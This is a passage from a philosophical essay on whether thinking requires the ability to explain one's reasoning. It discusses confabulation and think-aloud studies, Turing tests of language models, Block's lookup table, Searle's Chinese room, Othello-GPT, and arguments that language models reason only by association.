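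Gazzaniga attributes such explanations to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, and believes that everyone has one. The experimenters knew what had caused the action in these tests, which is a great advantage over the stocking experiment. But few people have had this operation, and P.S.'s right hemisphere understood more language than most. His speaking hemisphere also lacked information it would have received in an intact brain. His case shows that a person can explain an action fluently without knowing its cause, but it is weak evidence of how often other people do so.

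P.S. is also a puzzling case for premise (2). Choosing a shovel because of snow is sensible, but the hemisphere that made the choice could not explain it aloud. A defender of the premise might say that the choice came from a process in part of P.S., and that P.S. himself did not reason from the snow to the shovel. But his explanation about the chicken shed also came from one part of him, and it is hard to see why only the part that talks should count as the thinker.

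### Thinking aloud

In all these experiments, people explained themselves afterwards. In 1980 the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report their thinking accurately under the right conditions. On their theory, we can report the information we are attending to, but not the processes that bring it to our attention. If you multiply 17 by 6 in your head, you might say "ten sixes are 60, seven sixes are 42, so 102". You can say each number as it comes because you are attending to it, but you cannot report how you retrieved 42 from memory.

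Ericsson and Simon therefore recommended that people speak while they work, and say only what is already passing through their minds. People may put an image into words, though this takes a little longer, but they should not explain or justify each step, because that makes them think about things the task doesn't require. If people have to report afterwards, they should do so immediately, and the task should be short. The undergraduates who told LeFevre and colleagues how they had solved single-digit multiplications nearly met these conditions. As evidence that such reports can be accurate, Ericsson and Simon cited studies in which people's reports matched other records, such as how long they took and where they looked.

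Asking people to explain their reasoning during a task can change that reasoning. In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 comparisons, with nearly 3,500 participants, of people who spoke while doing a task and people who did it silently. Thinking aloud slowed people down but had practically no effect on how well they did (r = −0.03, where 0 means no effect). However, people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked silently.

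Ericsson helped to test his own theory here. Equal performance also does not prove that what people say is complete or true, since someone could leave out half the steps when speaking and still get the same score. Some experiments have found that speaking hinders people when the answer comes in a sudden insight, as it did with Maier's cords. Still, for tasks that people work through in conscious steps, such as mental arithmetic, thinking aloud is the best evidence that they can report their reasoning accurately and in order.

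Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking, but deny that this amounts to describing the process. They mention an acquaintance who was asked how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said that he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They reply that this only raises the question of how he remembered his uncle's name. That is a good point about memory, but the explanation criterion requires people to give the steps of their reasoning, not to explain how memory works. Intermediate results in the right order are often those steps.

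### Knowing what mattered in a choice

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found a way to check individuals' reports about their own choices. In each of three studies, about 300 people each made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each feature.

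To check these ratings, the researchers inferred from each person's choices how much weight they had given each feature. In the simplest model, a person multiplies each feature's score by its weight, adds up the results and chooses the option with the higher total. Suppose size has a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20. A home that scores 0.8 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen gets 0.60 + 0.02 = 0.62. One that scores 0.4 and 0.9 gets 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48, so the person picks the first. If someone often picked homes like the second, the researchers would infer different weights. The models also allowed for people using a single feature, giving equal weight to every feature that counts at all, or noting only which option is better on each feature. Most people used at least one of these shortcuts.

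People's reported weights matched the inferred ones well, with an average correlation per person of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at reporting how they had combined the features. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing.

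Morris and colleagues also applied the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They showed each observer all the choices one person had made and paid the observer for accurately inferring that person's weights and method. The observers' average correlations were lower than the choosers' own, by about 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Observers were also less likely to identify the right combination of shortcuts. So people seem to know something about their own choices that an attentive outsider cannot work out. This knowledge may come from introspection or from what they already knew about their own tastes. The researchers think prior knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

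Specialists had not expected people to do this well. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Their average prediction for the shortcuts, 36 per cent, was almost exactly right.

The design made self-knowledge easier in some ways. The researchers set out the features in a table and told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report on it. The questions also covered only those features. A person might know that she cared most about size and still not notice that she favoured whichever home appeared on the right. Her report could be accurate about her reasons but miss another cause, as could that of the shopper who chose the stockings that felt softest. This helps reconcile the results with those from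 1977, because people can be good at saying which considerations they weighed even if they are bad at detecting influences they would never have considered relevant.

### Giving reasons to other people

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that confabulated reasons are less of a failure than they seem. In a 2011 paper, *Why Do Humans Reason?*, and a book, *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that the ability to give reasons evolved mainly so that we could justify ourselves to others and persuade them. On their view, we reach most conclusions by intuition and look for reasons when someone may challenge us. For that purpose, a good reason is one the other person will accept, and it matters much less whether it describes how we reached the conclusion.

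This theory would explain why people easily find arguments for what they already believe and seldom look for arguments against it. It also predicts that people will judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Mercier tested this in 2016 with a version of the card trick. People answered reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. Later they evaluated arguments that supposedly came from someone else, one of which was their own. More than half of those who did not notice rejected their own argument, and did so more often when it supported a wrong answer.

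If people reason best when they exchange arguments, groups should also solve problems that individuals can't. In one well-known puzzle, people see four cards and must say which ones they need to turn over to check a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that about one student in ten solved a puzzle of this kind alone, while about three-quarters of small groups solved it after discussion.

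These results fit the theory but do not establish what reasoning evolved for. People may find arguments for their own beliefs more easily just because those arguments come to mind first. People also reason alone about practical problems, such as why a car won't start, with nobody to persuade. An argument persuades a careful listener only if its premises seem to support its conclusion, so a persuader must be able to recognise such support. Mercier and Sperber accept this, and think it is why discussion often leads people to better answers.

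If they are even roughly right, people often reach a conclusion first and find reasons for it when they need them, so premise (2) gets the usual order wrong. This is compatible with Brandom's standard, which requires a thinker to be able to defend a claim, but not with the view that a conclusion counts as thought only if the thinker can report what led to it.

### What adults can usually state

Typical adults can nearly always give some justification. People who had received the wrong photograph were no less likely than the others to offer a reason. Adults' justifications are often poor, since many people reject their own arguments when they think someone else made them, but premise (2) does not require good reasons.

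Adults can describe the steps of their reasoning if the steps come to mind one at a time and they describe them during the task or right after it. They can do this for a long multiplication, but not for a fact they recall, such as 7 × 8 = 56.

Adults often fail to give a full account of how they reasoned. They can say fairly accurately which features of a home mattered to them, but most cannot correctly describe how they combined those features, and they tend to miss influences that seem irrelevant. If thinking required a complete and accurate account of one's reasoning, most of the people who worked out how to tie Maier's cords together would not have been thinking when they did so.

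## Behaviour, inner organisation and consciousness as criteria

If premise (2) is false of the people who solved Maier's cord problem, something other than the ability to state reasons must make it true that they were thinking. Some philosophers propose behaviour as the criterion, and others propose the way a mind is organised, its goals or consciousness. Another candidate is rationality, which Stoljar and Zhang require. None of these criteria requires a thinker to explain itself, so a system that cannot do so might still meet them.

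### Turing's game and the oral examination

Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with one about a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer written questions from an interrogator, who tries to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In today's Turing test, the machine usually competes against a person of either sex, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human.

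Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction, though some people treat the figure as the pass mark. Turing also accepted that a machine might think in its own way and still play badly. Failing the game therefore does not prove that a system does not think, and the game has no bearing on whether lions and infants think, since they cannot play it.

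Turing's paper takes up explanation in its reply to the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that examiners already use a two-person version of his game, the oral examination, to discover whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner asking a machine about the line in its sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The machine says that "a spring day" would not scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

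The machine justifies its choice of words, but Turing's examiner never asks how it came up with the line. Shakespeare might have answered that question no better than the poets Socrates met in Athens. The examiner treats the machine's answers as evidence of understanding, as a teacher treats a pupil's written working. If this is correct, premise (2) confuses thinking with the usual evidence for it.

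The strength of this evidence depends on the questions. Someone could teach a parrot one reply, but it would be much harder to prepare it for the question about Christmas. Even a good answer may not show what produced it. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) discusses a case in which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns when translating a text about Vera T. Sós. It answered that Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport asks whether this was a real explanation or a rationalisation like those of some split-brain patients. Either way, the answer is a good justification, and it shows that the system can connect the name with the pronoun when asked. It does not show that the system used this connection when translating.

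### Whether language models pass

In the best-known recent experiments, by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, each judge exchanged messages with a person and a language model and then decided which was the person. According to *Who are you?*, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person in 73 per cent of games when its instructions gave it a personality to adopt. Popular AI (2026), in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*, reports that GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 also passed versions of the test. It also mentions a judge who was 87 per cent confident that GPT-4.5 was human because it had "human vibes".

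Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, called such claims premature. When he ran the game with GPT-4 and no time limit, only one participant mistook the model for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, so he suggested that short games might explain the earlier successes. A model newer than GPT-4 has since passed without a time limit.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran that test in Finnish, expecting the model to fail because its training data would contain much less Finnish than English. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and let it write its own instructions for playing a person. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 mistook the model for the human and 3 were undecided. These results give no sign that judges could tell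 the two apart, though a test with so few judges could miss a modest ability to do so.

The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. On about a third of the questions they relied mainly on style, especially colloquial Finnish, and were wrong more often than right. They did better when they looked for signs of a personal history or tested for known weaknesses of language models. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the game measures whether a system can present itself credibly as a member of a particular social world. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

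*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to six tasks, including conversation, describing pictures and estimating colours, with 1,916 human judges. The title suggests that some gap remains across these tasks as a whole. For conversation alone, there is now good evidence that ordinary judges often cannot tell a suitably instructed model from a person. But a judge who goes by slang or "vibes" is not probing for understanding, as the oral examiner does in Turing's sonnet example, so passing such a test is weaker evidence of understanding than Turing had in mind.

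### Block's table of conversations

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass even the most searching oral examination but, he argued, would have no intelligence. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had made a similar point in 1956.

In this thought experiment, programmers treat a whole conversation as one string of at most 10,000 typed characters, or roughly 1,800 words. They list every possible string and keep those in which the machine's side of the conversation makes sense. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored string that begins with it and types the reply that comes next. When the judge responds, the machine finds a string that begins with all three remarks so far and types the next reply, continuing this way until the conversation ends.

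If conversations use only 26 letters and a space, and shorter ones are filled out with spaces, there are 27 possibilities for each of the 10,000 characters. That gives 27^10,000 strings, or about 10^14,314. This is an upper limit on the size of the table, because almost all of these strings are gibberish. But even if only two characters made sense at each point, there would still be 2^10,000 strings, or about 10^3,010. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Nobody could build this machine, but Block needed it only to be possible in principle.

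If the judge asks what seven times eight is, the machine types "fifty six". If the judge asks why, it types "seven sevens are forty nine and seven more is fifty six". This is a perfect justification, and the machine could defend each step, but it is false as a process report because the machine never added seven to forty-nine. One could try to exclude the machine by demanding true process reports. But the programmers could have kept a string stating that the machine found its answer in a table. That report would be true, even though the machine would have found it in the same table.

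If Block is right that the machine does not think, then being able to explain one's reasoning is not sufficient for thinking. It could still be necessary, as the explanation criterion requires. But a machine's fluent explanations would not prove that it thinks, because Block's machine could give the same ones.

An obvious reply is that no real machine could use such a table, so a machine that passes a long examination must be doing something cleverer. Block could accept this, since he was arguing against the view that intelligence just *is* the capacity to respond sensibly. Passing can still be good evidence of intelligence when the alternative is physically impossible. A language model with ten trillion adjustable numbers has nowhere near enough storage for 10^3,010 conversations, so it cannot be answering new questions by looking them up in such a table.

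Others say that the answers do show intelligence, but that it belongs to the programmers who decided which strings made sense. The judge would then be like someone who hears a recording and thinks the singer is in the room. This is a sensible reply, and Block said something like it himself. The reply concedes his point, because the machine that gives the explanations is still not the thinker.

Rapaport, by contrast, argues that how a system passes is irrelevant to a judge, who responds to its output, just as we judge people without looking at their neurons. If "donkey work" produces everything that an expert looks for in intelligence, he thinks it is enough. By this standard, Block's machine would pass. But one reason we don't inspect other people's brains is that we already believe they work much like our own. If surgeons found a table of stored conversations in a neighbour's skull, most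 of us would reconsider whether he had been thinking when he talked with us.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) raises a similar doubt about programs of any kind. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He uses the rules to choose which characters to send back, identifying them only by their shapes. His replies convince the people outside that a native speaker is answering, but he understands none of the conversation. A computer running the same rules as a program would have nothing that he lacks, so he concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

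The room can account for its answers in two ways. People who ask in Chinese why an answer is right get a good justification in Chinese. If someone asks Searle in English, he can list every rule he followed, in order, but he cannot say why the answer is right or even what the question was. His list is an accurate process report that contains no reasons, much like an engineer's list of the multiplications in a neural network. So for premise (2) to be useful, the ordered steps it requires must be reasons from the thinker's point of view.

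The systems reply is that Searle is only part of a system that also includes the rule book and the slips of paper. Nobody expects a single region of the brain to understand English, and there is no more reason to expect Searle to understand Chinese. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, apply them in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, he argued, without understanding any Chinese.

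This answer assumes that if processes in Searle's head produced understanding, Searle himself would have it. Suppose the memorised rules let him haggle in Chinese over the price of noodles, although he cannot say in English what the conversation is about. A defender of the systems reply could say that his head contains two thinkers, only one of whom understands Chinese. This is hard to believe, although the cases of split-brain patients make the idea slightly more plausible.

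The systems reply shows that Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not settle whether the system understands it. But the only reason it gives for thinking that the system does understand is that its answers are good, and Block's machine gives good answers too. Searle thought that understanding depends on the biological powers of brains. On his view, a dog may understand something even though it cannot explain anything, and a computer does not understand anything merely by running its program, however much it can explain. Those who disagree with him need to say what kind of inner organisation a thinking program would have that Block's lookup table lacks.

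### Recombining concepts

Block's table has no connections between one thought and another. Its entries about a hungry dog and a hungry cat share some letters, but the machine does not use anything they have in common. Gareth Evans held in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that real thoughts must be connected. Under his generality constraint, someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also have the concepts needed to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F.

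Under Evans's generality constraint, anyone who can think that the dog is hungry and that the cat is asleep must also be able to think that the dog is asleep and that the cat is hungry. Someone who could think only the first two thoughts would not seem to have an idea of the dog separate from the idea of its being hungry. Evans limited the constraint to combinations that make sense, so it does not require anyone to be able to think that Tuesday is asleep.

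In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor argued that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner code. This would explain why thoughts recombine, because the symbol for the dog in the thought that the dog is hungry could also appear in the thought that the dog is asleep. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of inference relies on thoughts having this kind of structure.

Fodor's inner code is not English or any other language that people learn. He argued that a child learning the word "dog" must guess what it applies to, and so must already have a code in which to form the guess. The main objection is that this argument makes far too many concepts innate. By the same reasoning, a child would need a way of representing carburettors before learning the word for them.

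Neither Evans's constraint nor Fodor's theory requires a thinker to explain anything. Fodor's operations are mostly unconscious, and he credited infants and some animals with an inner code. The men with severe aphasia seem to satisfy Evans's constraint at least for numbers, since they could subtract 13 from 59 and 59 from 13. Lions are a more doubtful case. If observation showed that the lions that attack giraffes stuck in sand could never use what they had learned when they met a buffalo stuck in mud, we would have some reason to doubt that they had a thought about being stuck at all.

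Recombination is not enough for thought. A spreadsheet with one column of animals and another of conditions can pair any animal with any condition, but nobody supposes it has thoughts about dogs. Its entries would mean nothing without the people who use it, so a theory of thought also has to explain how inner states can be about the world.

### What language models represent

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models represent the world, and then whether they have beliefs, desires and intentions. A representation, in their sense, is an inner state that can be true or false of the world. They take five conditions from competing theories:

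(i) The inner states carry information about the world.

(ii) They help to cause what the system does.

(iii) The system uses them in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.

(iv) Relations among them mirror relations in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.

(v) A process of selection, such as evolution or training, has shaped them.

They argue that language models meet all five conditions, though some are matters of degree. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers never described the board or the rules, but the model learned to produce legal moves. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

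A good probe might itself compute the position from traces of the earlier moves, even if the model did not use it. So the researchers altered the activity that seemed to represent a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The model also played equally well in a quarter of the game's possibilities that the researchers had left out of its training, so it could not have memorised those games.

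Othello-GPT produces only moves and cannot say why it chose them, so it fails the explanation criterion as completely as a lion does. Yet the experiments are strong evidence that it represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves, though they do not show that it thinks. Other researchers have found that it relies partly on thousands of narrow rules, which looks less like reasoning from a few principles. Still, the case shows that researchers can study what a system's inner states represent, and how those states affect its behaviour, without asking it for an explanation.

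Goldstein and Levinstein also describe a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour dial. At first the network memorised its practice problems, getting them all right but doing badly on new ones, rather like a small version of Block's table. With more training it developed a general method, which places the numbers around a circle, and then lost the memorised answers. Both before and after the change, it could answer the practice problems correctly but could not explain its answers, so only new problems or an examination of its internal workings would reveal the difference.

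Other results are less favourable. Some models show a "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails when asked about B. This is more like a failure of recall than a violation of Evans's constraint, since the model can still form the sentence "B is A". People who know the alphabet well also have trouble reciting it backwards. Models have also failed simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle, although the failures Goldstein and Levinstein cite come from models of GPT-4o's generation.

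A map represents the world but has no beliefs or desires, so having them must take more than representation. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two theories of what else is needed. Interpretationists, among whom they count Davidson and Daniel Dennett, say that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. Representationalists such as Fodor and Dretske say that its inner representations must also play the right part in producing that behaviour. Neither theory requires the system to explain itself, although an interpretationist would treat any explanations it gave as more behaviour to interpret.

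AI agents that write software are the best evidence that AI systems have beliefs and desires. They divide a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes there is a bug in a file and wants to fix it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out, however, that users set the agents' goals and that each session starts without memories of earlier ones. The second point is weaker for products that save notes between sessions. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is instability, because a small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does.

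One response Goldstein and Levinstein suggest is that each session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. The second is hard to test, since almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone. If a model kept defending a correct answer to an increasingly annoyed user, that would be some evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but that the evidence on whether they have beliefs and desires is inconclusive.

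### Goals of one's own

Some philosophers think it matters a great deal that users set an AI agent's goals. An article from The Conversation, republished by ACS, an Australian computing society, argues that AI agents have no mental states at all. It starts from Franz Brentano's idea that every mental state is about something. According to the article, thinking about something means trying to pick out some aspect of the world, which is a task with a goal, so a being has mental states only if it has goals of its own.

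According to the article, AI agents do form complex and unexpected sub-goals, but these mean nothing apart from the aims of the people who program and instruct them. A footballer can have the sub-goal of running past a defender only because of a larger goal, such as scoring. The article argues that living beings generate their own goals because their mental activity grows out of the processes that keep their bodies alive. A thermostat regulates temperature without caring whether the room is warm, whereas an ant at least seems to care about its own life.

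If this is right, being able to explain one's reasoning matters very little to whether one thinks. An ant that can explain nothing would have a better claim to mental states than an AI agent that can account for every step of its work. The article does not rule out a thinking machine, but such a machine would have to be an artificial form of life.

The weakest step is the claim that thinking about something always involves trying to do something. A tune stuck in your head, or a memory that a smell brings back, is about something, although you may not be trying to think of it and may wish it would stop. According to the article, even seeing, which feels passive, is a task, because we use what reaches our eyes to orient ourselves. That is plausible for seeing, but it is harder to say what task we are performing when an unwanted memory comes back.

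It is also unclear why the origin of a goal should matter so much. If a surgeon secretly implanted in a woman a strong desire to paint, her thoughts about how to mix a green would still be real thoughts. A defender of the argument could answer that she now cares about painting, while an AI agent cares about nothing. This version is better, but it depends on what caring is rather than on who set the goal. If caring requires feeling, the argument becomes one about consciousness.

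### Consciousness and unconscious thought

ACS's article observes that theories of consciousness tend to assume that a being has mental states and then ask what makes some of them conscious. Searle reversed that order in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), arguing that a state is mental only if it could, in principle, become conscious. On this view, a sleeping woman still believes that Paris is in France, because she could become aware of the belief if someone woke her and asked. The fatty coating on her nerve fibres affects how she behaves, but it is not a mental state because it could never become conscious.

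Searle's argument starts from the fact that we always think of things in one way rather than another. A man who knows no chemistry may want water without wanting H₂O, although he would reach for the same glass in either case. When the desire is conscious, the difference is in how he thinks of what he wants. When it is unconscious, Searle thought there was only brain activity, and that no description of that activity could be used to tell which of the two desires the man had. He concluded that an unconscious desire is for water, rather than for H₂O, only because it could become a conscious desire for water.

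The consciousness criterion is the closest rival to the explanation criterion, since an adult who is conscious of a reason can usually state it. But Searle required only that a thinker could become aware of the state, and awareness does not require words. An infant or a dog could therefore meet his condition, while a machine incapable of consciousness could not, whatever it said about its reasoning. The criterion is difficult to apply to machines because there is no agreed test for whether one is conscious. It would also exclude from thought any of Fodor's operations on an inner code that nobody could become aware of.

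The main objection to Searle's argument is that inner organisation might explain the difference between wanting water and wanting H₂O. A desire for H₂O would lead someone to conclude that he wanted something containing hydrogen, but a desire for water would not do so by itself. If the two desires combine with other states in different ways, they can differ without either being conscious. Searle would reply that such connections are only more facts about causes in the brain. But the experiments on Othello-GPT suggest that such facts can at least help to identify what an inner state represents.

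There is also direct evidence for unconscious thought, though some of it is weak. Turing remarked that a burnt child who avoids fire is applying scientific induction, and that such applications are largely unconscious. He admitted that one could describe the child's behaviour in other ways, and habit is an obvious one. The mathematician Henri Poincaré reported that the solution to a problem came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, when he was not thinking about mathematics. He may have been working on it unconsciously, but a break can also help because people forget failed approaches.

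In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that people made complicated choices better after being distracted than after deliberating consciously. A large replication in 2015 found no such advantage. This counts against the claim that unconscious thought is especially good at such choices, but it does not show whether people think unconsciously at all.

In an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, people seemed to draw a conclusion from a premise they had not noticed, which is better evidence for simple inferences. Searle could answer that they would have noticed the premise if it had stayed on the screen longer, so their unconscious state was accessible in principle. That may save his criterion in this case, but the criterion would then count a state as thought even though the person was unaware of it and could not have reported it at the time.

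## Whether language models reason or only associate

Rationality is another proposed mark of a thinker. Stoljar and Zhang base their case against ChatGPT on it, and that case does not depend on whether ChatGPT can explain its answers. Gottlieb and colleagues, who reject it, set it out as an argument about language models in general:

(R1) If language models think, they are rational.

(R2) If language models think, they are not rational.

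So language models do not think.

If both premises are true, a model that thought would have to be both rational and not rational. Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct. They call an inference correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with. They present R1 as true by and large, which allows for the many mistakes psychologists have found in human reasoning.

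### What a model's evidence is about

The case for R2 starts from the fact that language models learn from text. Suppose a model concludes that Canberra is the capital of Australia. On Stoljar and Zhang's view, it could have concluded this only from beliefs about words, such as the belief that "Canberra" often follows "the capital of Australia is". But the conclusion is about a city, so the model would be confusing a word with the thing it names, a little like someone who argued that Canberra must have eight districts because "Canberra" has eight letters. If the conclusion were also about words, the inference might be correct, but the model would be thinking only about words.

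One objection to Stoljar and Zhang's argument is that facts about words can be good evidence about the world. If a thousand atlases print "Canberra" after "capital of Australia", a reader has good reason to believe them. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that the reader knows what the words mean and that atlases are usually reliable, whereas anything a model believed about atlases would again be about words. This answer resembles Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what it means, though Stoljar and Zhang distinguish their own argument from it.

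Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, addresses the related claim that models cannot think because they cannot sense the world. He argues that sophisticated thinkers could exist without any senses. He does not argue that language models are such thinkers, and the possibility of a mind without senses does not explain how a model would form beliefs about Canberra.

Othello-GPT, which learned only from lists of moves but represents the board, is a bigger problem for R2. If it has beliefs at all, some of them are plausibly about which squares are empty, and those beliefs do support conclusions about which moves are legal. In the same way, people receive patterns of light on the retina but form beliefs about tables. The example shows that what a system represents can differ from what its training data consisted of, though a critic could fairly object that a board position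 only summarises the moves, while Canberra is not a summary of anything in a text.

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein gives another reason to doubt that models are rational. He argues that any system that works by predicting the next word will give incoherent probabilities when asked to make predictions about the world. Someone with incoherent probabilities might think there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of no rain. They would then pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60 pence for one worth £1 if it doesn't, and lose 20 pence whatever happened. But people often have incoherent probabilities too. Goldstein's conclusion is about ideal rationality, while R2 requires the much stronger claim that most of a model's inferences would be incorrect.

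### Whether a thinker could be thoroughly irrational

Gottlieb and colleagues argue against R1. In their view, a system is irrational only if it makes incorrect inferences, and making any inference, even an incorrect one, is thinking, so an irrational language model would still be thinking.

This conclusion is true but does not refute R1. "If models are irrational, they think" and "if models think, they are rational" can both be true, as long as models are not irrational. Both are true of rocks, for example, which are not irrational because they do not reason at all. To refute R1, Gottlieb and colleagues need a possible system that thinks even though most of its inferences are incorrect, not just one that makes an occasional mistake, such as a pupil who gets one sum wrong.

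They come closer with Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory, on which inference follows rules built into the mind. The theory doesn't require these rules to be good. A mind might have a built-in rule that leads from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "the streets are wet" to "it rained". This rule is invalid, but wet streets are some evidence of rain, and Stoljar and Zhang count such support as enough. A better example would be a mind with only one, worse rule, which leads from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it rained" to "the streets are not wet".

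Stoljar and Zhang say that if we can never find one of a system's beliefs supporting another, it is better to assume that the system is not a thinker. Gottlieb and colleagues ask why that would be better than calling it an extremely irrational thinker. The best answer is that we decide what a belief is about partly by looking at what follows from it. If a state always leads a creature to expect dry streets and leave its umbrella at home, it is odd to call that state the belief that it rained. Wright used a similar idea to explain why sound inference matters to having beliefs.

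This answer suggests only that a thinker must get *some* inferences right, which is a weaker premise than R1. Someone who got only four in ten right would still have recognisable beliefs. If Stoljar and Zhang weaken R1 to match, they have to strengthen R2 to say that a thinking model would get practically none right, and Othello-GPT makes that hard to believe. So the argument from rationality does not show that language models do not think.

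### Thinking by association alone

R2 says that models would not be rational, which leaves open that they are neither rational nor irrational. Gottlieb and colleagues think this is the likeliest possibility if models think at all. A mind that only associated ideas would make no inferences, good or bad. Their argument has two premises:

(A1) If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition between two mental states, and rational considerations cannot, the transition is probably associative.

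(A2) This is true of every mental transition in a language model.

It follows that if language models think, they probably think only by association. Gottlieb and colleagues do not claim that the models have mental states. If the models do have them, and their argument works, premise (1) of the four-line argument is false, because the models would think without reaching any conclusions for reasons.

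A dog that has learned to salivate at the sound of a bell will stop if the bell keeps ringing and no food arrives. This is called extinction. Counterconditioning gives something the opposite value, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. Arguments don't change associations this way. In an example from Mandelbaum, someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomits. The smell still makes them feel sick even after they learn that somebody had poisoned that portion.

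The word "directly" in A1 excludes interventions like brain surgery, which could disrupt an inference as easily as an association. Gottlieb and colleagues then go through four ways of changing a language model.

Pre-training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts the next token better. Suppose a model has seen only Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It will always continue "sleep" with "furiously". If engineers then pre-train it further on all of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", it will gradually switch to something like "peacefully". Gottlieb and colleagues regard this as a clear case of extinction.

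**Fine-tuning** is further training for a particular purpose. In one common form, people rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. A model that has learned from internet forums to reply "That's a stupid question" will stop if raters keep giving that reply low scores. Gottlieb and colleagues call this counterconditioning and compare the low score to an electric shock. They define positive and negative values by their effect on behaviour, so they do not assume that the model feels anything.

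**Adjusting settings.** A model's temperature setting controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At a higher temperature, a model that always answered "France" when asked where Paris is might sometimes answer "France, which is in Europe". Changing the temperature is neither conditioning nor an appeal to reason. Gottlieb and colleagues compare it to wiring electrodes to someone's brain so that she thinks of food whenever she tries to solve an equation. We would learn nothing about how she was thinking before from the change the electrodes cause.

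They are right about temperature, but their conclusions about the two kinds of training are less well supported. Repeated examples can change inferences as well as associations. Someone who concludes that a bird is white because it is a swan will stop, with good reason, after seeing enough black swans. Rewards are not decisive evidence either, because a pupil who gets marks for correct proofs may learn how to prove things. Nanda's network for modular addition first memorised its practice problems and then developed a general method under the same kind of training. So how engineers change a model is weak evidence of what kind of process they have changed.

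The fourth way is chatting, which Gottlieb and colleagues concede is the hardest case for them. A user can give a model what look like reasons, and the model often responds appropriately. It can also pick up a new pattern from a few examples. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model will pair 4 with 9, which fits the rule y = 2x + 1. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this seems to be learning and does not look much like association.

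### A counterexample in conversation

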